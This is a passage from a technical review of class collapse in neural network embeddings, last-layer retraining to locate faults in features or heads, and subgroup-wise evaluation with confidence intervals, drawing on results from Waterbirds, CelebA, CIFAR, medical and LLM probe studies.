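- The class centres become equally far from their common centre and from one another. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle.
- The weights of the classifier head line up with the class centres.
- The head ends up choosing the class with the nearest centre.

The usual measure of the first property for K classes is

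NC1 = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Σ_W and Σ_B are the covariance matrices within and between classes, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, which here divides the within-class variation by the between-class variation in each direction. It gives zero weight to any direction in which the class centres don't differ.

With five classes, the class centres differ in at most four directions, while a ResNet-18 embedding has 512. NC1 therefore doesn't measure spread within a class in the other 508. A value near zero shows that the classes are compact in those four directions relative to the distances between them, but it doesn't show that their subgroups have merged.

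Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, favours this shrinking because it is convex in the class scores. Two examples of a class with margins of 1 and 3 have an average logistic loss of 0.181, but if both had a margin of 2, the average would be 0.127. More generally, as Kothapalli explains, replacing all the scores in a class with their average never raises the expected cross-entropy loss. Any difference between bicycles and motorcycles that changes their "vehicle" scores only adds to the loss.

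This argument applies to the scores, not directly to the embedding. A difference between two subgroups in a direction that the head ignores does not affect the classification loss, though a penalty on large weights may gradually remove it.

Collapse is also far from complete on harder tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that, in the original experiments, variation within classes was about 0.0001 times the variation between them on MNIST but exceeded it on a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 during standard training on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse on any. Class collapse is therefore a poor explanation for the low worst-group accuracy on these benchmarks.

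### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang and colleagues tested whether collapse erases subclasses. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into five pairs, such as airplane with dog. NC1 fell as expected, and the embeddings formed five clusters.

They then measured the average squared distance between the embeddings of every pair of original classes. Airplane embeddings were close to dog embeddings, but closer to those of other airplanes. The embeddings grouped by original class early in training and by merged label later, but the later grouping did not fully replace the earlier one. The pattern remained after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

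To see how much information remained, Yang and colleagues took the embeddings in each merged class, mapped them to two dimensions with t-SNE and divided them into two clusters with k-means. They then trained a linear probe using the resulting ten clusters as labels. The probe reached more than 93% accuracy on the original test set, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels from the start. The procedure relied on knowing that each merged class had exactly two parts.

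In the opposite experiment, the researchers split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. The network first formed ten clusters rather than twenty, and traces of the original ten remained at the end of training. The embedding evidently depends on the structure of the images as well as on the labels.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a small network separates two clusters that share a label. The proof is for artificial data and covers a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't show that the separation lasts.

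### Subclasses that appear and then fade

Xue and colleagues found a very different outcome with *supervised contrastive learning*, which trains the feature extractor to place examples of the same class close together. For two embeddings u and v from one class, the usual loss is

−log(e^(u·v/τ) / Σ_w e^(u·w/τ)).

The sum covers the other embeddings in the batch, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The loss falls as u becomes more similar to v and less similar to the rest.

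In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with only the 20 broad labels, then used linear probes to test how well its embeddings separated the 100 finer classes. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, with some subclasses reaching around 80%, and then dropped. Accuracy on the broad classes never fell, so a developer watching only that figure would have seen no reason to stop training.

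The final subclass accuracy was 26.1%. Each broad class contains five equally common subclasses, so a classifier that always got the broad class right and picked the subclass at random would score 20%. Only a little information about the subclasses therefore survived.

Their theory explains part of this. In a linear model, every solution with the lowest possible loss places all the training examples of a class at one point. On new examples, some of these solutions still separate the subclasses almost perfectly, but the one with the smallest weights doesn't separate them at all. Xue and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns a subclass feature early. They don't prove that the feature later disappears, although this happens in simulations and in the CIFAR-100 experiment. They conjecture that simplicity bias causes this disappearance, as training moves towards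 a solution with smaller weights.

### Why the two results differ

| | Yang and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 5 arbitrary pairs of classes | 20 natural groups of 5 classes |
| Loss | Ordinary classification | Supervised contrastive |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Long training | Subclasses still visible after 1,000 epochs | Subclass accuracy falls after about 200 epochs |
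| Final subclass accuracy | Over 93% | 26.1% |

The choice of loss is a plausible cause. A classification loss depends only on the head's scores, so subclasses can remain separate in directions that don't affect those scores. The contrastive loss compares whole embeddings, so it penalises differences in any direction.

But the data may matter just as much. A crab is much harder to tell from a lobster than an airplane is from a dog. When Yang and colleagues trained on the natural CIFAR-100 groups with their own method, crabs and lobsters mixed together. The subclasses separated much better when they grouped the 100 classes at random. Their 93% is close to a best case, because labels in practice usually group things that look alike.

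Training length alone can't explain the difference, because the structure that Yang and colleagues found was still present after 1,000 epochs. However, their evidence for that run is a distance chart and a t-SNE map of one merged class, which could miss a partial loss. Optimiser settings also matter, since some of the nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) they tried preserved the subclasses better than others. The structure also depended on the architecture, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design.

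The method used to read out the subclasses is a less likely explanation. t-SNE can make a tiny gap between clusters look large, but a linear probe trained on the true labels, without t-SNE, performed about as well. Both groups also tested their probes on new images. The remaining differences in Xue and colleagues' embeddings may still have been too small for their probe to detect, though a probe with larger weights might have found them.

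In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) also used supervised contrastive learning on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 and tested it with a linear probe on the 100 finer ones. They got 56.1%, more than twice Xue and colleagues' figure. The two training setups differed in several ways, including Chen and Fu's added classification loss. The amount of subclass information lost therefore depends heavily on the details of training.

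Long training runs that differed only in the loss, with the same images, labels, network and probe, would help settle the question. It is also unclear whether simplicity bias is the right explanation. Researchers still disagree about which kind of simplicity, small weights or low rank, gradient descent favours in problems like this.

### Losses that keep some spread

Several remedies add a term to the loss that keeps the members of a class apart. Chen and colleagues combined the supervised contrastive loss with one that places two versions of the same image close together and different images of the same class far apart:

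L = (1 − α) L_class + α L_spread.

A small α left the classes collapsed, and a large α scattered the points of all classes evenly. The subclasses formed visible clusters only in a fairly narrow range in between.

Spreading out a class's images isn't enough to keep similar ones together, because the loss doesn't determine which image goes where. If half of a class's bicycles swapped places with half of its motorcycles, the spread would stay the same, and a flexible enough network could reach the same loss. Training on altered versions of each image helps, since two bicycles may look more alike after cropping or recolouring. Chen and colleagues found that removing these alterations lowered subclass accuracy by 35.4 points.

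They also added an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so its embedding has to retain details that the class label leaves out. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on the finer classes after training on the broad ones. The "no labels" column is for contrastive learning that ignored the broad labels.

| Dataset | Supervised contrastive | With spread term | With spread term and autoencoder | No labels |
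|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2 broad classes) | 51.8% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 58.7% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven subclasses | 49.8% | 53.5% | 59.7% | 56.4% |
| MNIST | 95.4% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 43.9% | 45.8% | 49.6% | 44.9% |

The full method gained an average of 11.1 points over supervised contrastive learning. But ignoring the labels gained 8.2 points, more than the 7.3 from the spread term alone. Much of the benefit on these fine-grained tests thus comes from undoing damage that the broad labels caused. Xue and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-100, where combining the supervised and unsupervised losses raised subclass accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%.

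Chen and colleagues also clustered the new embeddings to estimate subgroups, then trained a classifier with group DRO on the estimates. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 66.1% for the same procedure with supervised contrastive embeddings and 88.9% for group DRO with the true subgroup labels. Yet the subgroup estimates were only slightly better, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 24.8 out of 100, up from 19.4. Better separation of the subgroups therefore may not explain the large gain on CelebA, and Chen and colleagues say the relationship needs more study. Worst-group accuracy rose by 1.8 points on Waterbirds and fell by 0.7 points on skin lesions.

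### How much spread is best

In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), Lee, Oh and colleagues derived an exact condition for avoiding collapse. Their spread term is the standard contrastive loss without labels, which contrasts each image with images from every class, including its own. They argue that this is safer than Chen and colleagues' version, which, used alone, can push members of a class farther from each other than from other classes.

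For m equally large classes with many examples each, the lowest total loss avoids collapse only if

α > m / (m − 1 + e^(m/((m − 1)τ))).

To avoid complete collapse with ten classes, α must exceed about 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9, about 0.55 at 0.5, and only about 0.00015 at the common setting of 0.1. The threshold is higher when there are fewer examples per class (n), and it is always above 1/n, which is about 0.005 for batches with 200 images per class. Complete collapse is therefore easy to avoid at a low temperature, but exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee a useful amount of spread.

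Beyond a certain point, spreading out the members of a class also has to bring the classes closer together. This is because Lee and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1, so the average variance within classes plus the variance between class centres can't exceed 1.

They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with different values of α, then fitted linear probes for 11 other image datasets:

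| α | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on 11 datasets | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% | 36.05% | 62.04% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.16% | 35.45% | 62.10% |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.42% | 37.35% | 62.39% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% | 38.48% | 62.78% |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.72% | 35.99% | 61.56% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% | 36.46% | 60.73% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% | 30.40% | 46.19% |

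Moderate spread was best, but only about one point better than near-collapse. Training without labels was about six points worse than the best setting, and more than 16 points worse on dog breeds. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, that ignoring the labels helped. The results probably differ because ImageNet's labels are already quite specific, so training on them teaches the model useful distinctions instead of erasing them.

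The best amount of spread also depends on the task. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, it was between about 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 0.133 for ImageNet. Lee and colleagues' theory predicts how much spread a loss will produce, and it matched their CIFAR-10 measurements well. But finding the best amount still requires testing on the task of interest, ideally on the subgroups that matter.

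### Large pretrained models

Evidence on whether large language models and many large image models avoid class collapse is limited and mixed. One might expect them to avoid it because they don't train on a few broad class labels for hundreds of epochs.

In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) treated next-word prediction as classification, with each of 29,233 tokens (words or word parts) as a class. This breaks the usual conditions for neural collapse because the classes are very uneven in size and outnumber the embedding's dimensions, the same text can have several valid continuations, and training stops long before the errors reach zero. They still found that variation within classes fell as models got larger and trained longer. Models with less of this variation also tended to predict new text better, even among models that differed only in their random starting points.

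For a language model, a merged subgroup would be a set of different contexts that lead to the same next word. Wu and Papyan measured the general trend towards collapse, but not whether such contexts became impossible to tell apart. Their largest model had 205 million parameters and trained on simple children's stories, so the result may not extend to today's much larger models.

Collapse can also happen without labels. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026) studied a self-supervised model of graphs, which learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of its input. Its embeddings varied widely overall but were constant within each hidden category in the data. Standard checks for collapse missed this because they measure variation across the whole dataset. The paper also proves that the training loss can be the same whether or not the model keeps the information within categories,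 so monitoring the loss doesn't help detect the problem. As a fix, the paper proposes removing the category information from what the model has to predict.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that a self-supervised embedding can work well on a new task with few labels if each class is compact in the directions that separate it from other classes, even if it varies in other directions. That variation may contain the distinctions that a later task needs.

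The pressure towards compact classes thus seems to extend beyond small supervised networks. None of these studies measured subgroup separation in the largest current models, so it is still unknown whether the pressure merges important subgroups there.

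## Telling a fault in the features from a fault in the classifier

Low accuracy on a subgroup doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. The feature extractor may have mixed the subgroup's examples with those of another class, or it may have kept them separate while the classifier put the boundary in the wrong place. Ordinary training can cause either fault. The difference matters because fitting a new classifier takes minutes, while improving the features usually means retraining the network.

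### Replacing only the head

One way to locate the fault is to keep the feature extractor and replace the head:

1. Freeze the feature extractor and compute embeddings for labelled examples that it did not see in training.
2. Fit a new linear head to a set with equally many examples from every subgroup.
3. Score the old and new heads on each subgroup separately, using examples that neither head has seen.
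4. Calculate the neighbour purity of the subgroup's members, using the class labels.

In the balanced set, each background appears equally often with each kind of bird. The background alone gives no information about the label, so the new head has to use other features.

| Accuracy, old head | Accuracy, new head | Neighbour purity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | Isolated subgroup, with the fault in the head |
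| Low | High | Low | Mixed in by distance, but separable along some direction |
| Low | Low | Low | Mixed-in subgroup, with the fault probably in the features |
| Low | Low | High | Isolated subgroup that no flat boundary can separate |
| High | High | High | No fault on this task, but subgroups may be merged |

Waterbirds on land may have low purity but still score well under a new head. They looked mixed in with landbirds on Zhang and colleagues' map, yet a new head classifies most of them correctly. If so, replacing the head is enough for classification, but a nearest-neighbour search would still return landbirds.

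A linear head can misclassify even a subgroup with high purity if the subgroup lies directly behind the other class, like the cluster at (15, 0) in the earlier example with 1,000 points. A curved boundary could still classify the subgroup correctly.

Detecting merged subgroups requires a different probe, because class labels can't reveal them. The new head has to predict the subgroup, such as bicycle or motorcycle. If its accuracy on held-out examples is close to chance, the subgroups are probably merged.

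### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced this test in 2022, called it *deep feature reweighting*, and used it both to diagnose the fault and to repair it. They drew balanced sets from the validation data by keeping every example of the smallest subgroup and an equal number from each of the others. Each set had few examples relative to the 2,048 numbers in each embedding, so the researchers fitted the head with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. They then averaged ten heads, each fitted to a different balanced set.

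| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, old head | Worst-group accuracy, new head | Overall accuracy, old head | Overall accuracy, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Worst-group error fell by 72% on Waterbirds and 78% on CelebA, so most of the failure there was in the head. Overall accuracy also fell, which can happen even when the new head uses the features well. Background predicts the label in most pictures like those in the training set, and a head that ignores background loses that information.

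An experiment with artificial images shows when the test can find a fault in the features. Kirichenko and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, which showed either digits, clothing, or cars and trucks. In training, the top half always matched the label, and the networks scored 0% on the worst group when the halves disagreed. A new head could still recover the lower half when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label only 99% of the time in training, the new head succeeded on all three kinds of picture.

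Retraining the head also helps explain why other remedies work. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. With retrained heads, the figures were 91.1% and 90%, so group DRO's advantage had come mainly from a better head rather than better features.

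*BiasFlow* (2026) reports results on CelebA that fit this explanation. Balanced heads fitted to several frozen, trained networks reached worst-group accuracies of about 79% to 84%. The network trained with group DRO scored 86.3% with its original head but only 40.7% with a new head fitted to the ordinary, unbalanced training data. *BiasFlow* cautions against attributing this drop entirely to the head or to gender, since the fitting procedure also affects the result. Even so, the same features can give high worst-group accuracy with one head and low accuracy with another.

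### When a new head gives a misleadingly low score

The balance of the head's training data matters more than the retraining itself. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training set and in the set used to retrain the head. Worst-group accuracy improved substantially only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original. Someone who retrains the head on data with the original imbalance could therefore blame the features for a fault in the head.

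Equal subgroup sizes aren't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the subgroups approached equal size. Another head might do better than a balanced one, so a balanced head's score is only a lower limit on the accuracy the features allow.

The usual penalty on large weights can also hide useful features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that it favours directions in which the embeddings vary most. If λ_k is the variance along direction k, and v_k is the head's weight after rescaling every direction to the same variance, the penalty is proportional to

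Σ_k v_k² / λ_k.

Under an L2 penalty on the head's weights, a direction with a hundredth of the variance incurs 100 times the penalty for the same effect on the output. If the background varies more than the bird's shape, the head will tend to use the background.

*Whitening* rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance, which removes this preference. It raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, without using subgroup labels. It also improved balanced heads on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to them on CelebA or MultiNLI. A low probe score is stronger evidence against the features if it persists after whitening.

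### Subgroups that a new head doesn't fix

Medical images have given less clear results than Waterbirds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested a skin cancer classifier. Almost half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. For the test, the researchers pasted patches into some malignant images.

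| Subgroup | Old head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper highlights that accuracy on malignant images without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But benign images without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%.

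The patch may not explain much of the original failure, because the old head was about equally accurate on malignant images with and without a patch. The original training set had more than seven times as many benign images as malignant ones, whereas the new head was trained on equal numbers of each. This change alone would make the new head classify more images as malignant, raising accuracy on malignant images and lowering it on benign ones.

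Le and colleagues also found individual numbers in the embedding that responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. The head can give each of these numbers only one weight, but it might still cancel out the patch by combining several numbers. Mixed responses therefore don't prove that the features are inseparable.

Izmailov and colleagues found that a new head often brought little improvement on the chest X-rays with and without drains. The old head may already have used the features about as well as a linear head can. The remaining gap could come from the features or from the labels and images.

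Two other 2026 studies found failures that persisted under different heads or losses, but neither rules out the possibility that a better head would fix them. *SpurAudio* (2026) examined sound classifiers that learn a class from one or five examples. Accuracy fell when the background sounds changed, and it did so with four kinds of head and at every layer tested. But a head fitted to so few examples has little chance to learn which sounds are background.

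*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models trained with two losses recognised only 9 and 7 of 116 cells of one type, and attributes this to the embedding. For two other cell types, with three training examples each, a balanced probe found information that the trained heads had missed. The researchers fitted and scored that probe on different parts of the test set, so it may have had more examples of these cells than the original heads did.

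### Averaging models trained on uneven data

A head can also stop matching its features without any shortcut such as a background. In *federated learning*, several computers, called clients, each train a copy of a model on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages the copies' weights. This method works less well when the clients' data have very different mixes of classes.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) tested whether averaging destroys the features or only the head's ability to use them. Ten clients trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds. The researchers then froze the features and fitted a new linear probe on the full training set. Separately, they adjusted the existing head using 200 balanced examples.

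| Split of classes between clients | Original head | New probe | Head adjusted on 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 68.3% | 68.5% | 65.9% |
| Slightly uneven | 63.8% | 67.5% | 64.0% |
| Uneven | 55.5% | 66.9% | 60.9% |
| Very uneven | 43.1% | 64.7% | 53.3% |

The model's own accuracy was 25.2 points lower with the very uneven split than with the even one, while the probe's was only 3.8 points lower. The averaging therefore preserved most of the information that a linear head can use.

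The adjusted head recovered much less, reaching 53.3%. The paper takes this as a sign that the features had also deteriorated. That is possible, but five passes through 200 examples may be too little training. The same adjustment lowered the accuracy of the evenly trained model.

With the very uneven split, the model's accuracy was 0% on cats and deer. The probe's 64.7% is an average over all ten classes, so it doesn't show how well those two classes recovered. The paper also reports a search for a small part of the network that could recognise each class, and the parts found for cats and deer scored 100%. But this score is measured only on pictures of the target class, so a part that labelled every picture "cat" would also score 100% on cats.

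### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A common objection to these experiments is that a strong probe, given enough labelled examples, may learn the task on its own. Its accuracy would then show what the probe can build from the embedding, not what the network learned in training.

If a developer wants to know whether a new head would fix the model, high accuracy on held-out examples is enough. A claim that training taught the network to recognise birds also requires a comparison with features from a network without that training.

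Izmailov and colleagues fitted a balanced head to a ResNet-50 that had trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.2%. Training the features on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network, accuracy was 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. The features for recognising birds had mostly come from ImageNet, so success on Waterbirds is weak evidence that ordinary training learns good features despite a shortcut. The results on artificial stacked images are better evidence, because those networks started without ImageNet training.

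The evenly trained model is a useful control in the federated experiment. Its probe was only 0.2 points better than its original head, so a new probe doesn't automatically add 20 points. A probe on an untrained network of the same design would be another useful comparison, because even random filters preserve some information about an image.

Researchers can also train the same probe on an arbitrary task, such as sorting bird species into two groups assigned by coin toss, and then test it on new pictures of the same species. A probe that does almost as well on this task as on the real one is probably flexible enough to learn many groupings, so its score on the real task is weak evidence of how the features are organised. Simpler probes and smaller training sets reduce this risk, but they are more likely to miss information that the features contain.

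### What an accuracy gap implies about the embedding

The accuracies themselves set a limit on how similar two subgroups' embeddings can be. Suppose two subgroups have the same label, and their embeddings have distributions P₁ and P₂. The head assigns that label to every point in some region C of the embedding space. C is the correctly classified region for both subgroups, so their accuracies are

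a₁ = P₁(C) and a₂ = P₂(C).

The *total variation distance* between the distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one region. C is one such region, so

|a₁ − a₂| = |P₁(C) − P₂(C)| ≤ TV.

This holds for every head that uses only the embedding, whether or not its boundary is flat. If two subgroups are completely merged, TV is 0 and every head is equally accurate on both. If TV is 0.05, no head's accuracy can differ between the two subgroups by more than five points.

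The subgroups must have the same label, because a waterbird and a landbird with identical embeddings get the same prediction, which is right for only one of them.

TV also determines how well anyone could guess the subgroup from the embedding. If both subgroups are equally common, the best rule is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time. A simple rule is to guess the subgroup with higher accuracy when the head is right and the other subgroup when it is wrong. If the accuracy gap is g, this rule is right (1 + g)/2 of the time.

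Suppose each subgroup has 100 examples, and the head's accuracy is 90% on the first and 60% on the second. The head gets 150 examples right, 90 of them (60%) from the first subgroup, and 50 wrong, 40 of them (80%) from the second. The simple rule therefore guesses the subgroup correctly for 130 of the 200 examples, or 65%, so TV is at least 0.30.

Sohoni and colleagues get the same 60% and 80% from the same accuracies. Their appendix covers only two subgroups of equal size and doesn't state the bound in terms of total variation. A larger accuracy gap raises only the minimum separability, because two perfectly separable subgroups can have the same accuracy, so their claim in the main text that a larger gap means more separable subgroups is not strictly true.

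Subgroups can have similar accuracies without being merged in the embeddings. On Waterbirds, Le and colleagues measured 96.5% accuracy for waterbirds on water and 72.9% for those on land with the old head, so TV was at least about 0.24. With a new head on the same embeddings, the accuracies were 95.1% and 92.6%, but the subgroups were just as separable as before.

When the failing subgroup is rare, it also makes up a smaller share of the errors. In the Waterbirds training set, only about 5% of waterbirds are on land. Among 1,000 waterbirds with that mix, the old head would misclassify about 33 on water and 14 on land if its accuracy on each background stayed the same. Waterbirds on land would make up 29% of the errors, far above their 5% share of the waterbirds but still a minority.

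### Separation along a single direction

The bound doesn't guarantee visible clusters. Suppose two subgroups have embeddings with 2,048 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and differ only in the mean of one coordinate. Along that coordinate, one subgroup's mean is 2 units from the boundary and the other's is 0.5 units from it, both on the correct side, so the accuracies are 97.7% and 69.1%.

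A rule using that coordinate could guess the subgroup correctly 77% of the time. But the typical distance between two points is 64.00 within a subgroup and 64.02 between subgroups, so neighbour purity calculated with subgroup labels would be close to 50%, and k-means would probably fail to separate the subgroups.

CelebA seems to be a real example. Sohoni and colleagues found that clustering the model's features separated men from women poorly within each hair-color class, despite the large accuracy gap. Yet in *BiasFlow*, linear probes trained on gender labels predicted gender from the features of similar networks with roughly 90% to 93% accuracy.

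## Checking subgroups that are known in advance

If a test set records attributes such as age, sex or background, a developer can score each subgroup separately instead of relying on one average. Researchers call this *disaggregated evaluation*. It has four steps:

1. Choose the subgroups and the score before looking at any results.
2. Compute the score in each subgroup and count the examples behind it.
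3. Attach an interval to each score to show how precise it is.
4. Report the lowest score and how far it falls below the score for everyone else.

Accuracy by subgroup can reveal both mixed-in and isolated subgroups, though it doesn't tell them apart, and it can miss merged ones.

The right score for comparing subgroups depends on how people will use the model. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) recommends comparing the share of cases missed for a sepsis alert, because a missed case can be fatal, and *calibration* for a predicted risk of death. Calibration means that among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% die. Only patients who have the disease count towards a missed-case rate, so if 10% of a subgroup of 300 have it, the rate is calculated from only 30 people.

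Step 4 compares the subgroup's accuracy with that of everyone else because overall accuracy includes the subgroup, which makes the gap look smaller. If the subgroup makes up a share p of the data, the gap between its accuracy and the overall accuracy is only (1 − p) times the gap between its accuracy and everyone else's. For example, a subgroup with 40% of the data that is 10 points less accurate than the rest is only 6 points below the overall figure. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also compares each subgroup with everyone outside it in its significance tests.

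### Intervals and the lowest of many scores

Suppose a classifier is right on 24 of a subgroup's 30 examples, or 80%. A *Wilson interval* contains every true accuracy p that fits reasonably well with the observed accuracy a on n examples:

|a − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for p gives the two ends of the 95% interval, with z = 1.96:

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a model classifies 24 out of 30 examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 63% to 90%. At the same accuracy on 300 examples, the interval narrows to 75% to 84%. Even a perfect 30 out of 30 gives an interval of 89% to 100%. The 41.1% accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured on CelebA's 180 blond men has an interval of 34% to 48%, far below the overall accuracy of 94.8%.

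Each interval describes one subgroup, chosen in advance. The lowest score of many is a different quantity, because a subgroup can come last through bad luck. Suppose 50 separate subgroups have 30 examples each, and the true accuracy is 80% in all of them. The number of correct answers in each follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 19 or fewer is 2.6%. The chance that at least one of the 50 subgroups scores that low is

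1 − (1 − 0.026)⁵⁰ ≈ 73%.

The lowest subgroup score averages 62%, although the true accuracy is 80% in every subgroup. A score of 19 out of 30 has a confidence interval of 46% to 78%, which excludes the true value. A developer who looked only at the worst subgroup would therefore usually find a statistically significant failure that doesn't exist. With 300 examples per subgroup instead of 30, the lowest score would average about 75%.

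A *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. For 50 subgroups, 95% intervals become 99.9% intervals, and the interval for 19 out of 30 widens to between 35% and 85%. This makes real failures harder to detect. If a subgroup of 30 had a true accuracy of 60%, its uncorrected interval would fall entirely below 80% about 71% of the time, but its corrected interval would only 29% of the time.

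### Crossed attributes

A model can be equally accurate across groups when each attribute is checked separately, yet still fail on a combination of attributes. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. If accuracy is 95% for younger men and older women but 65% for older men and younger women, the average is 80% for men, women, younger people and older people.

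The number of examples per subgroup falls quickly as attributes are combined. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, and 59,049 subgroups if each attribute can also be left unspecified. A test set of 10,000 examples has fewer than ten per full combination on average, and many combinations will be empty.

In Roy and colleagues' simulated patient data, race has five categories and insurance has four, but only 14 of the 20 possible combinations appear in the results. The smallest combination, uninsured Black patients, has 30 people. Crossing race with insurance gave the largest gap in error rates of any attribute or pair, 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest combination had about three positive cases. Roy and colleagues report this gap without a significance test and don't count it as a finding.

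In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) tested models that classify faces by gender on groups defined by combining attributes such as race and age with lighting and image quality. On the UTKFace dataset, a ResNet-50 classified 92.34% of images correctly overall but only 65.91% in the worst group. The paper gives no intervals or group sizes, but the smallest group that could produce 65.91% has 44 images, 29 of them correct, which would give a confidence interval of 51% to 78%. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a low score, even for the worst of several hundred groups, but it may exaggerate the gap.

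Group DRO, which trains the model to do better on its worst group, reduced the gap from 26.4 to 16.7 points. But almost three points of that reduction came from lower overall accuracy. The worst group's accuracy rose to 72.73%, which would mean only three more correctly classified images if the group still had 44. A gap is hard to interpret without the overall accuracy, the worst group's accuracy, and the number of examples used to calculate each.

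Aslam and colleagues ignore groups below a minimum size that they don't state. Such rules avoid unreliable estimates but leave the smallest groups unexamined. In the example with ten attributes, a minimum of 30 could exclude most of the test set if the data were spread fairly evenly across groups. An audit should at least report how many examples its minimum excludes. Merging categories, such as neighbouring age bands, brings some of those examples back into the audit, but can average a failing group with one the model handles well.

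### A probe that misses one kind of error

Disaggregated evaluation also applies to probes trained on a language model's internal embeddings to detect when its answer is false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested such probes on two kinds of false answer. In the first, the model has little information about the subject and produces something unrelated. In the second, it follows a real but misleading association, such as answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

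For Llama-3-8B, 7,381 of the 8,787 false answers were of the unrelated kind. A probe separated these from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but a probe for false answers based on misleading associations reached only 0.69. The embeddings of these misleading-association answers largely overlapped with those of correct answers, much like a subgroup mixed in with the rest of the data.

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind. If one probe achieved both scores, its AUC on the natural mix would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89, which would largely hide the weakness. A single probe trained on both kinds scored only about 0.8 on the unrelated errors.

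The categories are somewhat circular. The researchers blocked the model's access to the subject's name and counted an error as a misleading association if the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer. These errors therefore resemble correct answers partly by definition, although changing other parts of the network gave the same pattern.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a single probe to predict whether a reasoning model had solved a maths problem. The probe's overall AUC was 0.81. With a cutoff of 0.5, it missed 47% of the wrong answers that another attempt could have fixed, but 81% of those in which a single step had ruined an otherwise recoverable solution. A probe with a different training design, using the same embeddings, reversed which kind of wrong answer was rated more likely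 to be correct, so the difference between the two kinds depends on the probe as well as the features.

### When an audit finds nothing

Roy and colleagues built KAISEN to test the audits. They simulated patients for 16 diseases, with 15 recorded attributes and known causes of unequal performance, then violated the audit's assumptions one at a time. They point out that an audit can find no disparity for at least three reasons, which its output doesn't distinguish: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small to reveal one.

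| Part of the audit | Result under good conditions | Condition that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
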